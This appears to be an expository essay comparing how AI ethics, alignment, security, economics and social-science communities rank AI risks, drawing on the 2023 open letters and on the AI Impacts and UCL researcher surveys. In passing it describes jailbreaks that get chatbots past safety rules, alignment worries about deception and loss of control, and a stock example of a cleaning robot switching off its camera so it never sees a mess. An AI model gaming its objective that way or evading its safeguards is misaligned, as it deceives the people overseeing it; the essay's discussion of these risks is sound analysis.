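# Disciplinary divides in how experts rank AI risks

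## Five expert communities and what a risk ranking contains

Experts disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence deserve attention first. These harms range from biased hiring software to, on some accounts, human extinction. The disagreement is partly between fields. Researchers on AI ethics and fairness tend to start with discrimination and unaccountable decisions by systems already in use. Alignment researchers tend to start with the loss of control over very capable future systems. Security specialists, economists and other social scientists have their own priorities. The best-known dispute is between ethics and safety, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe it as a struggle over scarce attention, preparedness and funding. This dispute also influences which risks governments and companies act on.

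### The five communities

AI ethics and fairness research covers discrimination, accountability, transparency and power in AI systems already in use. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, trace it to data-mining researchers who noticed bias in their own tools, and to ProPublica's investigation of racial inequality in software for pretrial detention. Researchers met early on at *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a 2014 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, whose organisers cited growing anxiety about automated decisions in employment, healthcare, education and policing. Such workshops led to a separate conference, now called ACM FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018 and brought together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. The field studies how decisions affect the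 people or groups subject to them. At that first conference, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) presented *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that classify gender from a photograph. It compared error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, because a single accuracy figure would have hidden any difference. Researchers in this field usually name entrenched bias, lost accountability and weakened due process first, and they also ask whether a machine should make the decision at all.

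Alignment research is work on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue the goals their makers and users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a forerunner of the field, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine built to win a war game on points might sacrifice national survival to do so if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later tied the problem to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then framed it as an engineering problem of preventing accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, train carelessly or make other implementation errors. A stock example is a cleaning robot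 that switches off its own camera so that it never sees a mess. Alignment researchers study the model and usually ask what it would do with more capability or less supervision. They rank deception, unintended goals and loss of control highest. Alignment is part of AI safety research, which also includes other technical work on preventing severe harm.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date security research on machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter and leave the message readable. Security specialists ask what an attacker wants, knows and can do, which is the core of a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks along those lines. Typical first concerns are poisoned training data, stolen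 information and "jailbreaks", inputs that make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use a dispute over jailbreaks to explain how security differs from safety. Critics argue that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for a bomb are naive and impractical, so little harm follows. Security specialists consider the jailbreak a failure even if the instructions are useless, because it got past the guardrail.

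Economists came to AI through an older question about how machines affect work. David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821, in which he conceded that new machines could hurt labourers. Economists usually study a market and ask who gains and who loses compared with a world without the technology, and what it would cost to change the result. Lost jobs, lower wages, inequality and the dominance of a few large firms tend to rank highest among the AI risks they name. They also put prices on harms, and often discount future ones.

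The other social scientists are mostly sociologists, political scientists and scholars of science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace both AI ethics and AI safety partly to science and technology studies, along with safety engineering and the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued in 1984 that accidents are to be expected in complex, tightly linked systems such as nuclear plants. These social scientists study institutions, such as a welfare office, a company or a regulator, and ask who can overrule the software and who answers for it when it fails. The risks they raise early are slower ones, such as fading skills, emotional reliance on chatbots, manipulation, and a gradual loss of human influence over decisions.

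These boundaries are loose, and many people belong to two communities. Kasirzadeh works in philosophy and software research at Carnegie Mellon University, and also at Google DeepMind. The NIST taxonomy of attacks has co-authors from the American AI Safety Institute and the British AI Security Institute. Alignment researchers borrow mechanism design from economics, in which one chooses an outcome and then designs incentives that produce it. Dean and colleagues caution that the communities' names are misleading, since nearly everyone involved wants systems that are both safe and fair. The groups differ in how they turn safety and fairness into research problems.

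### The parts of a ranking

Ranking one risk above another involves judging how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it would happen, who would bear it, whether anyone can reduce it, and what that would take. A published list of top risks rarely shows these judgments separately.

The standard way to combine the first two is to calculate expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends ranking risks this way and then dividing effort in proportion. But experts who agree on both figures can still rank risks differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose two experts agree on the following estimates for the next five years. Faulty hospital software that underestimates how ill patients from poor districts are has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people, an expected toll of 900 deaths. An AI-assisted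 biological attack has a 0.1% chance of killing 2 million, an expected toll of 2,000. If one expert ranks by expected harm, the attack comes first.

Now suppose they also agree that $100 million would halve the deaths from the hospital software but would cut the risk of an attack by only 5%. The money would then save an expected 450 lives if spent on the hospitals and 100 if spent on biosecurity. Among experts who accept all these forecasts, those who rank by what the next dollar can achieve put the hospital software first, and so do those who think that patients whom society already treats badly have a stronger claim to help.

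Lengthening the time horizon, the period over which one judges a risk, changes the ranking only if the two risks grow at different speeds, for instance because AI systems become more capable while hospitals repair their software, or if the expert weighs future deaths differently from present ones. If both rates stay constant, extending the example from five years to a century multiplies both expected tolls by about twenty and leaves their order unchanged.

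Even the probability can mean different things. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the route to a fault may trigger it every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million times. A long enough record of past failures usually gives a fair estimate for accidents, but attackers adapt, so security specialists prefer to plan for the worst case. Estimating a risk also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because they think it depends on the application.

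Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took apart the most common label for the whole dispute in a similar way. When people call a concern "near-term" or "long-term", they may mean any of four things:

- whether it involves today's AI systems or much more advanced ones
- whether its effects come soon or far in the future
- how certain it is
- how extreme it is

Risks do not always fit the usual camps, because a near-term technology can have long-term effects. For example, today's biased systems could leave inequalities that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that a central cause of the divide is the choice between focusing on extreme harms and focusing on more certain ones, since the largest conceivable harms are often the most speculative.

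### Worries, forecasts and priorities

Much confusion comes from treating worries, forecasts and priorities as the same thing. A worry is what someone names when asked what concerns them about AI, with no probability and often no date. A forecast gives a probability to a defined event by a defined time, such as a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people before 2031. A priority is a claim about where the next hour or dollar should go. People can worry most about something they think unlikely, or prioritize a modest risk because reducing it would take little time or money.

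Only forecasts can be scored against events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a low average over many questions is a sign of skill. Superforecasters are generalists with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts. They are a useful comparison group because they seldom have a career in AI at stake. But their records come from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody can yet check whether their skill carries over to forecasting extinction by 2100.

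In a well-known exchange, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on their being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the real disagreement was over priorities, namely how important and how tractable the problem is today, which a survey of forecasts could not settle. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars is also about priorities. His point is that no one can work on the danger productively yet, and he leaves open whether it will ever arrive.

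The two complaints that ethics and safety researchers most often make about each other are also about priorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call them the distraction argument and the scoping argument. The distraction argument is that attention to improbable catastrophes takes talent and money away from helping people whom AI already harms. The scoping argument is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to implement. Someone could accept either complaint without changing their forecasts.

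### Four explanations and what each predicts

Why would the fields rank risks differently? Four explanations recur, and each has consequences that one can check.

The most familiar possible cause of the disagreement is time horizon. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes forecasts of future capabilities over various horizons as a common feature of AI safety research, while fairness researchers mostly examine systems in use. If time horizon is the cause, the fields' rankings should be closer when everyone considers the same period, such as the next five years. Even then, an expert who expects very fast progress will picture much stronger systems within those five years than a colleague who does not, so any remaining gap may be a disagreement about the pace of AI.

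Different standards of evidence may also explain the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh contrast AI ethics, which centres on tangible harms and injustices, with AI safety, whose researchers try to prevent dangers before they occur. A researcher who wants documented victims may give little weight to an argument about a future system, while one who fears an irreversible disaster would consider it too late to act once the harm is documented. If this explanation is right, evidence that both sides accept should narrow the gap. That is a real restriction, because a laboratory test of a model may not persuade AI ethics researchers, and interviews with benefit claimants may not persuade AI safety researchers. The cleanest test would be an event that both sides had agreed in advance would change their minds.

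Professional incentives, including salaries, grants, and the good opinion of colleagues, may also affect rankings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats money and competition as contributing factors in the divide between ethics and safety, but calls it simplistic to blame them alone. Social pressure may matter as much. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues to describe an AI safety community with close networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of uniform thinking. If incentives drive rankings, employer or funder should predict them within a single field, so alignment researchers at AI companies would rank risks differently from those at universities. A correlation would still be hard to interpret, because people also choose employers who share their views.

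The remaining possible explanation is that experts define harm differently. Some count deaths or money, while others count violated rights or lost power, and a risk that is enormous by one measure can be small by another. Definitions also matter in practice. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts a narrow meaning of AI safety, focused on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks, because that meaning determines which risks trigger action under companies' own safety frameworks. Under this definition, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a problem of the most advanced systems. If differing definitions of harm explain the split, experts from different fields should agree more once they all rate risks on a common scale. That agreement would need careful interpretation, because whoever writes the scale decides how to weigh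 different harms, such as deaths against the collapse of a democracy.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and they can reinforce each other. For example, a funder interested in the far future will tend to hire people who already think about it. All four explanations also assume that the fields differ enough to need explaining. The difference between two fields' averages could be small compared with the spread of opinion within each field, in which case someone's field would be a poor guide to what they fear most.

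## The open letters of 2023 and expert opinion before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within six months the dispute between ethics and safety researchers had moved from conferences into the newspapers. Most of the coverage was about three short public texts. Signing one is weak evidence of how someone ranks risks, because people can sign the same text for different reasons, but the signers are often treated as two opposing camps.

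### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and other AI development could continue. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Some early signatures were fake, and PC Gamer, in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, mentioned false entries for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

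The letter covered other risks besides losing control of advanced AI. One of its four opening questions concerned propaganda, and another concerned jobs. The policies it proposed included watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to cope with disruption to democracy. It also cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a FAccT conference paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had warned that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb the biases of their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it.

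On 31 March the four replied. They supported some of the proposals, including watermarking, which they had recommended themselves in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that the harms are already here and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. Regulators should therefore work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

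The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* followed on 30 May. Its signers agree, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The center kept the text short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks.

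The sentence expresses a priority without making a forecast. It contains no probability, date or remedy, and it does not compare extinction with discrimination or job loss, so people with quite different views could sign it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier signed it, but wrote on his blog the same week that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. By signing, he meant that AI posed a risk that deserved serious attention, as pandemics and nuclear war do.

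In June, researchers connected with FAccT published their own statement about the harms of AI, and Gebru and some Google DeepMind researchers signed it. VentureBeat also quoted Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, whose working group on AI policy held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention. So by mid-2023 there was already a public position between the two camps.

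### The distraction argument and its test

The critics' central objection was the distraction argument. Laid out in full, it has four steps:

1. Journalists, legislators and funders have limited time and money for AI.
2. Extinction is a vivid story with famous backers, so it takes up a large share of both.
3. Less is left for harms that are already happening, and lawmakers write rules for hypothetical machines.
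4. People whom AI already harms pay for this, while the companies responsible escape scrutiny.

In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Bender described extinction scenarios as imaginary and said they drew attention away from synthetic media that pollutes the supply of information; discrimination in housing, employment and justice; exploited workers; data theft; and environmental damage. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, wrote that each risk in the pause letter was a futuristic version of a problem that was already hurting people. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* presents a letter in which Gebru, the internet scholar Safiya Noble and others objected that technology executives had defined the risks in the media for too long, while the harms fell disproportionately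 on the signers' own communities.

One reply is that the amount of attention that goes to AI can grow, even though attention overall is limited. A warning about extinction may interest a legislator who had never thought about AI, and who then also holds a hearing on hiring software. Another reply is that some remedies serve both purposes, as the shared support for watermarking shows, and the same could be true of audits and liability rules. A third is that diverting money is a mistake only if the money would have done more good where it was. That depends on how likely and how preventable a catastrophe is, which is what alignment researchers and their critics disagree about.

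Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In all groups, people were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

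This is good evidence against the claim that the public forgets about bias when it hears about extinction. It is much weaker evidence about the third step of the argument, because people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, but a grant or an hour of a committee's time can't be used twice. The experiments did not measure research funding or legislation, and reading a few headlines may not have the same effect as years of coverage. A test of the funding claim would have to track spending, for example by checking whether funders who took up catastrophic risk gave less to fairness research afterwards.

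A recent poll fits the experimental result. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) covered a new round of such warnings. A month later, in October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

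### Machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The best evidence on whether ChatGPT changed expert opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It asked machine-learning researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2023 results with those of 2022. "Human-level AI" here means what the surveys call high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

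| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Where they had published | two conferences | two conferences | five conferences and a journal |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that its long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
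| Median chance that inability to control AI causes the same | not asked | 10% | 10% |

The expected date of human-level AI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months around the release of ChatGPT. The larger sample does not seem to explain the jump, since the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The exact dates are less reliable than the direction of the change, because they depend on how the question was asked. In 2023, half of the respondents were asked for the chance of human-level AI by certain years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years, while the other half were asked for the year matching a given chance, and their answers implied 17. For the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the expected date was 2116.

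The median estimates of extinction did not change, and the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. So researchers expected human-level AI much sooner but did not think it more likely to end in disaster. These estimates are rough. The median for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, and the word "control" may have brought a vivid scenario to mind.

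Concerned researchers may have inflated the figures by answering more often, since the response rate was 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this made little difference, because the invitations did not mention risk, and because respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but people who have hardly considered a question may write 5% simply to mean "unlikely".

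A change in timelines can change how someone ranks AI risks, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that human-level AI is certain to arrive, that it carries a 5% chance of extinction, and that any disaster follows at once. The chance of extinction would then reach 2.5% by 2060 on the 2022 dates, and by 2047 on the 2023 dates. Someone who thinks about the next 25 years should therefore rank extinction higher, but someone who thinks about all future generations has little reason to, because the total risk is the same.

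It is unknown whether researchers reordered their concerns, because the survey did not ask about a range of them until 2023. That year, respondents judged how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, then dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control of populations (73%) and worse inequality (71%). Grace and colleagues point out that a high score could mean respondents thought a scenario was likely, disastrous or both.

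Respondents in all three surveys answered a question about how much priority society should give AI safety research. The share who wanted it to have more priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT, and the share grew only slightly after 2022. The survey's definition of safety research included policy research, and one version of the question also named work on bias, so the rise is weak evidence of growing concern about extinction in particular. In 2023, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

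These figures are now dated. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and promised the results in October 2025, but had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. A separate survey of 4,260 researchers had a different sample and a 4% response rate, so it cannot simply extend the series. More recent evidence is thinner. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher's account of a meeting in October 2026, describes university colleagues as still a bit more cautious about speculation than others. But AI can already do so much that worrying about advanced AI no longer takes much speculation, and researchers struggle to name a task that they are sure AI will remain unable to do for long.

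Opinion on the speed of progress may have moved further. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

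### Ethics researchers, economists and security specialists since 2022

No comparable before-and-after survey seems to exist for ethics researchers, economists or security specialists. There are only scattered publications and public statements, which can show that a field has taken up a subject but not that it has changed its ranking of the risks.

Economists write more about extinction than they used to. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites two economics papers with existential risk in their titles, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a third, from May 2026. An economist can still model extinction but worry more about wages. Some economists have also joined AI researchers in giving policy advice. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Monika Schnitzer sat with Bengio on an expert council that published a European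 AI strategy in September 2026, with resilience to AI crises among its five urgent objectives.

The evidence for the other two fields is mainly individual cases. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. In comments supporting the statement, two researchers backed a slower pace for reasons that fit their own fields. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws, a traditional security concern that became more pressing because attackers' tools improved. Laura Weidinger, who led a 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models, wrote about governance, safety and the public interest and did not mention extinction.

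In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed a broader group of 350 experts, who still put social and political risks near the top. Their main concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining power over their regulators. This survey cannot show a trend either, because there is no earlier round to compare it to.

### The camps in 2026

The demand for a slowdown has spread well beyond the people who made it in 2023. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures. Bengio and Hinton signed it, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu, who is best known in AI debates for his work on automation and inequality, and public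 figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

Company leaders have also changed their positions. In September 2026, as laboratory staff resigned and issued public warnings, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of the most advanced systems, and Altman agreed, as *Who Can Say No?* recounts. Some former opponents have since signed joint statements. It is therefore harder to tell which side someone took in 2023 from their current view on how fast AI should advance.

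The disagreement about motives has lasted longer. Kohout (2026) responded to that month's headlines in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* by analysing the ideology of the technology industry, much as the critics of the pause letter had done. Readers who suspect the industry's motives may trust a warning less when it comes from a company's chief executive.

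## What AI researchers say when asked for their greatest worry

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers to rate scenarios from a list or to estimate the probability of an outcome the designers had chosen. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team from University College London (UCL), instead let researchers answer in their own words when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team classed only 3.4% of the answers as existential risk and presents this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. But the figure depends heavily on how the team sorted the answers, and it cannot be compared directly with a probability.

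### The survey and its categories

The team drew its sample from 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language, dated January 2020 to February 2024. The papers were on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review. They had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them at random. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box. The paper's 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started, while the analysed responses come from 4.3% of those invited.

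About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. The sample includes engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, but the team did not publish a comparison by discipline. The survey therefore cannot measure how much, say, ethics and alignment researchers differ.

In all, 3,718 people wrote something in the box. The team tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful, and then sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. These are the leading worries and some others that matter for the dispute between ethics and safety:

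| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
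| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk comes sixteenth on the full list, but someone who fears losing control of AI could have been counted in any of several categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4%. Because one answer could count in more than one category, their true combined share is between 4.0% and 8.4%. At the top of that range, they would come fourth, ahead of jobs. Adding the categories for advanced AI and unspecified safety raises the maximum to 12.0%. Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment.

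Merging categories also raises the totals for other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Bias and inequality, central concerns of AI ethics, add up to at most 8.3%, almost the same as the maximum for the three categories on control and extinction. So on these narrow definitions, neither side of the best-known dispute reflects the greatest worry of more than about a twelfth of AI researchers. A broader definition of ethics that includes privacy, power concentration and irresponsible deployment raises the maximum to 19%.

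Another problem is that the categories mostly record the cause of a harm, not its size. "Malicious use" could mean a phone scam or an engineered virus that kills millions. One answer in this category explicitly dismisses rogue superintelligence, but Karanam notes that few people who wrote about misuse described a specific case, so it is impossible to tell how many respondents had a catastrophe in mind.

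### One top worry against a probability

The 3.4% and the 5% median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys can both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of widespread AI misinformation at 95%, and all of them name misinformation as their top worry. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, even though none of them named it as their top worry.

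The results are harder to reconcile if people rank risks by expected harm. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most of the risks in the UCL table could plausibly cause. If the UCL respondents would also have said 5%, most of them either do not rank their worries by expected harm, do not mean 5% literally, or are picturing an outcome that doesn't kill everyone.

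AI Impacts accepts that the last of these is possible, since some of its respondents wrote about bad outcomes other than extinction. It is more sceptical about the second. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before giving estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from a standard question. AI Impacts replies that this is a single surprising result, and that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The reply is reasonable, but an effect of that size is a good reason not to rely heavily on the exact number.

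O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities. They argue that the questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leave them no way to frame the risk differently. They cite research in the sociology of technology that predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed.

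Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell objected that the organisers still had not recruited from AI ethics conferences such as FAccT. Her criticism is the most serious for comparing disciplines, because a survey that recruits few ethics researchers cannot show what they think.

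AI Impacts agrees that the answers are not reliable forecasts, but defends collecting them for two reasons. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses can refute that. Policy also rests on guesses about the future, even when nobody writes them down, so it is better to hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people. AI Impacts also criticises the UCL survey's methods. The UCL team offered respondents no payment, whereas AI Impacts paid its own $50 and had a much higher response rate. People with strong feelings about AI may therefore be more overrepresented in the UCL data, although nobody knows which way that would push the results.

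Both surveys are useful, but they measure different things. The UCL data show which risks come to mind first, and the AI Impacts probabilities show that many researchers do not rule out disaster. Neither survey measured where researchers think additional time or money should go, so the UCL paper's summary that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks is stronger than the data support.

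### The same people, asked differently

How a question is asked can change which worries a group mentions most. The UCL respondents also ticked possible harms on a list taken from a survey of the British public. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% chose misinformation and fake news, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent, 59% chose more cybercrime and 47% chose less social interaction. Only 8.8% of answers to the open-ended question mentioned misinformation, and 4.0% mentioned privacy.

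Unlike the question about one top worry, the list let people choose as many harms as they liked and reminded them of harms they might not have thought of. If every researcher considered privacy the second-greatest worry, nearly all of them would choose it from the list, but almost none would name it as their top worry. People do seem to have many worries at once. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for each of the eleven scenarios, at least a third of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

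A list has its own bias, because respondents can only choose worries that someone thought to include. The UCL survey used a list written for the public, which may partly explain why researchers and the British public agreed on the top three harms.

The criterion experts are asked to apply can affect a ranking as much as the format of the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), overreliance on AI came eighth among 24 risks when a panel of 272 experts named their top concerns, but twentieth in specialists' ratings of severity. The problem is not limited to AI; Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) examined open questions about nuclear war in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*. When two fields seem to rank AI risks differently, it is worth checking first whether they answered the same question.

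### Beliefs about AGI, and gender

Everyone in the UCL survey answered the same question, so differences between groups are easier to interpret. One of the clearest is between respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and those who did not. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks, although the survey did not define the term. About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Roughly 5% of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

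This split makes sense, since people have little reason to fear a machine they don't expect anyone to build. But the great majority of those who expected AGI also named a different worry. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very capable AI does not by itself make people cautious.

The split also doesn't show that time horizon explains the disagreement. The question gave no date, so someone who expected AGI by 2030 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both call it inevitable. Those who called it inevitable also worried more about privacy (5% against 2%), a difference that chance alone would produce only about once in 50,000 tries. Privacy is a present-day concern, and neither distant timelines nor fear of superintelligence obviously explains the gap.

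Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%). O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted something like this from feminist sociology, which holds that people's social position influences which problems they consider important. The gap may also be partly one between fields, if more of the women worked on fairness or on applications where bias is a familiar problem. The published comparisons do not separate the two explanations.

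All these answers are from the summer of 2024. Researchers may have become more worried since then, given the support for a slowdown that Sandle reported in November 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents a delayed survey from that year, already describes researchers as expecting advanced AI sooner than before.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

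The UCL survey shows what worries researchers more clearly than why it worries them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field's survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

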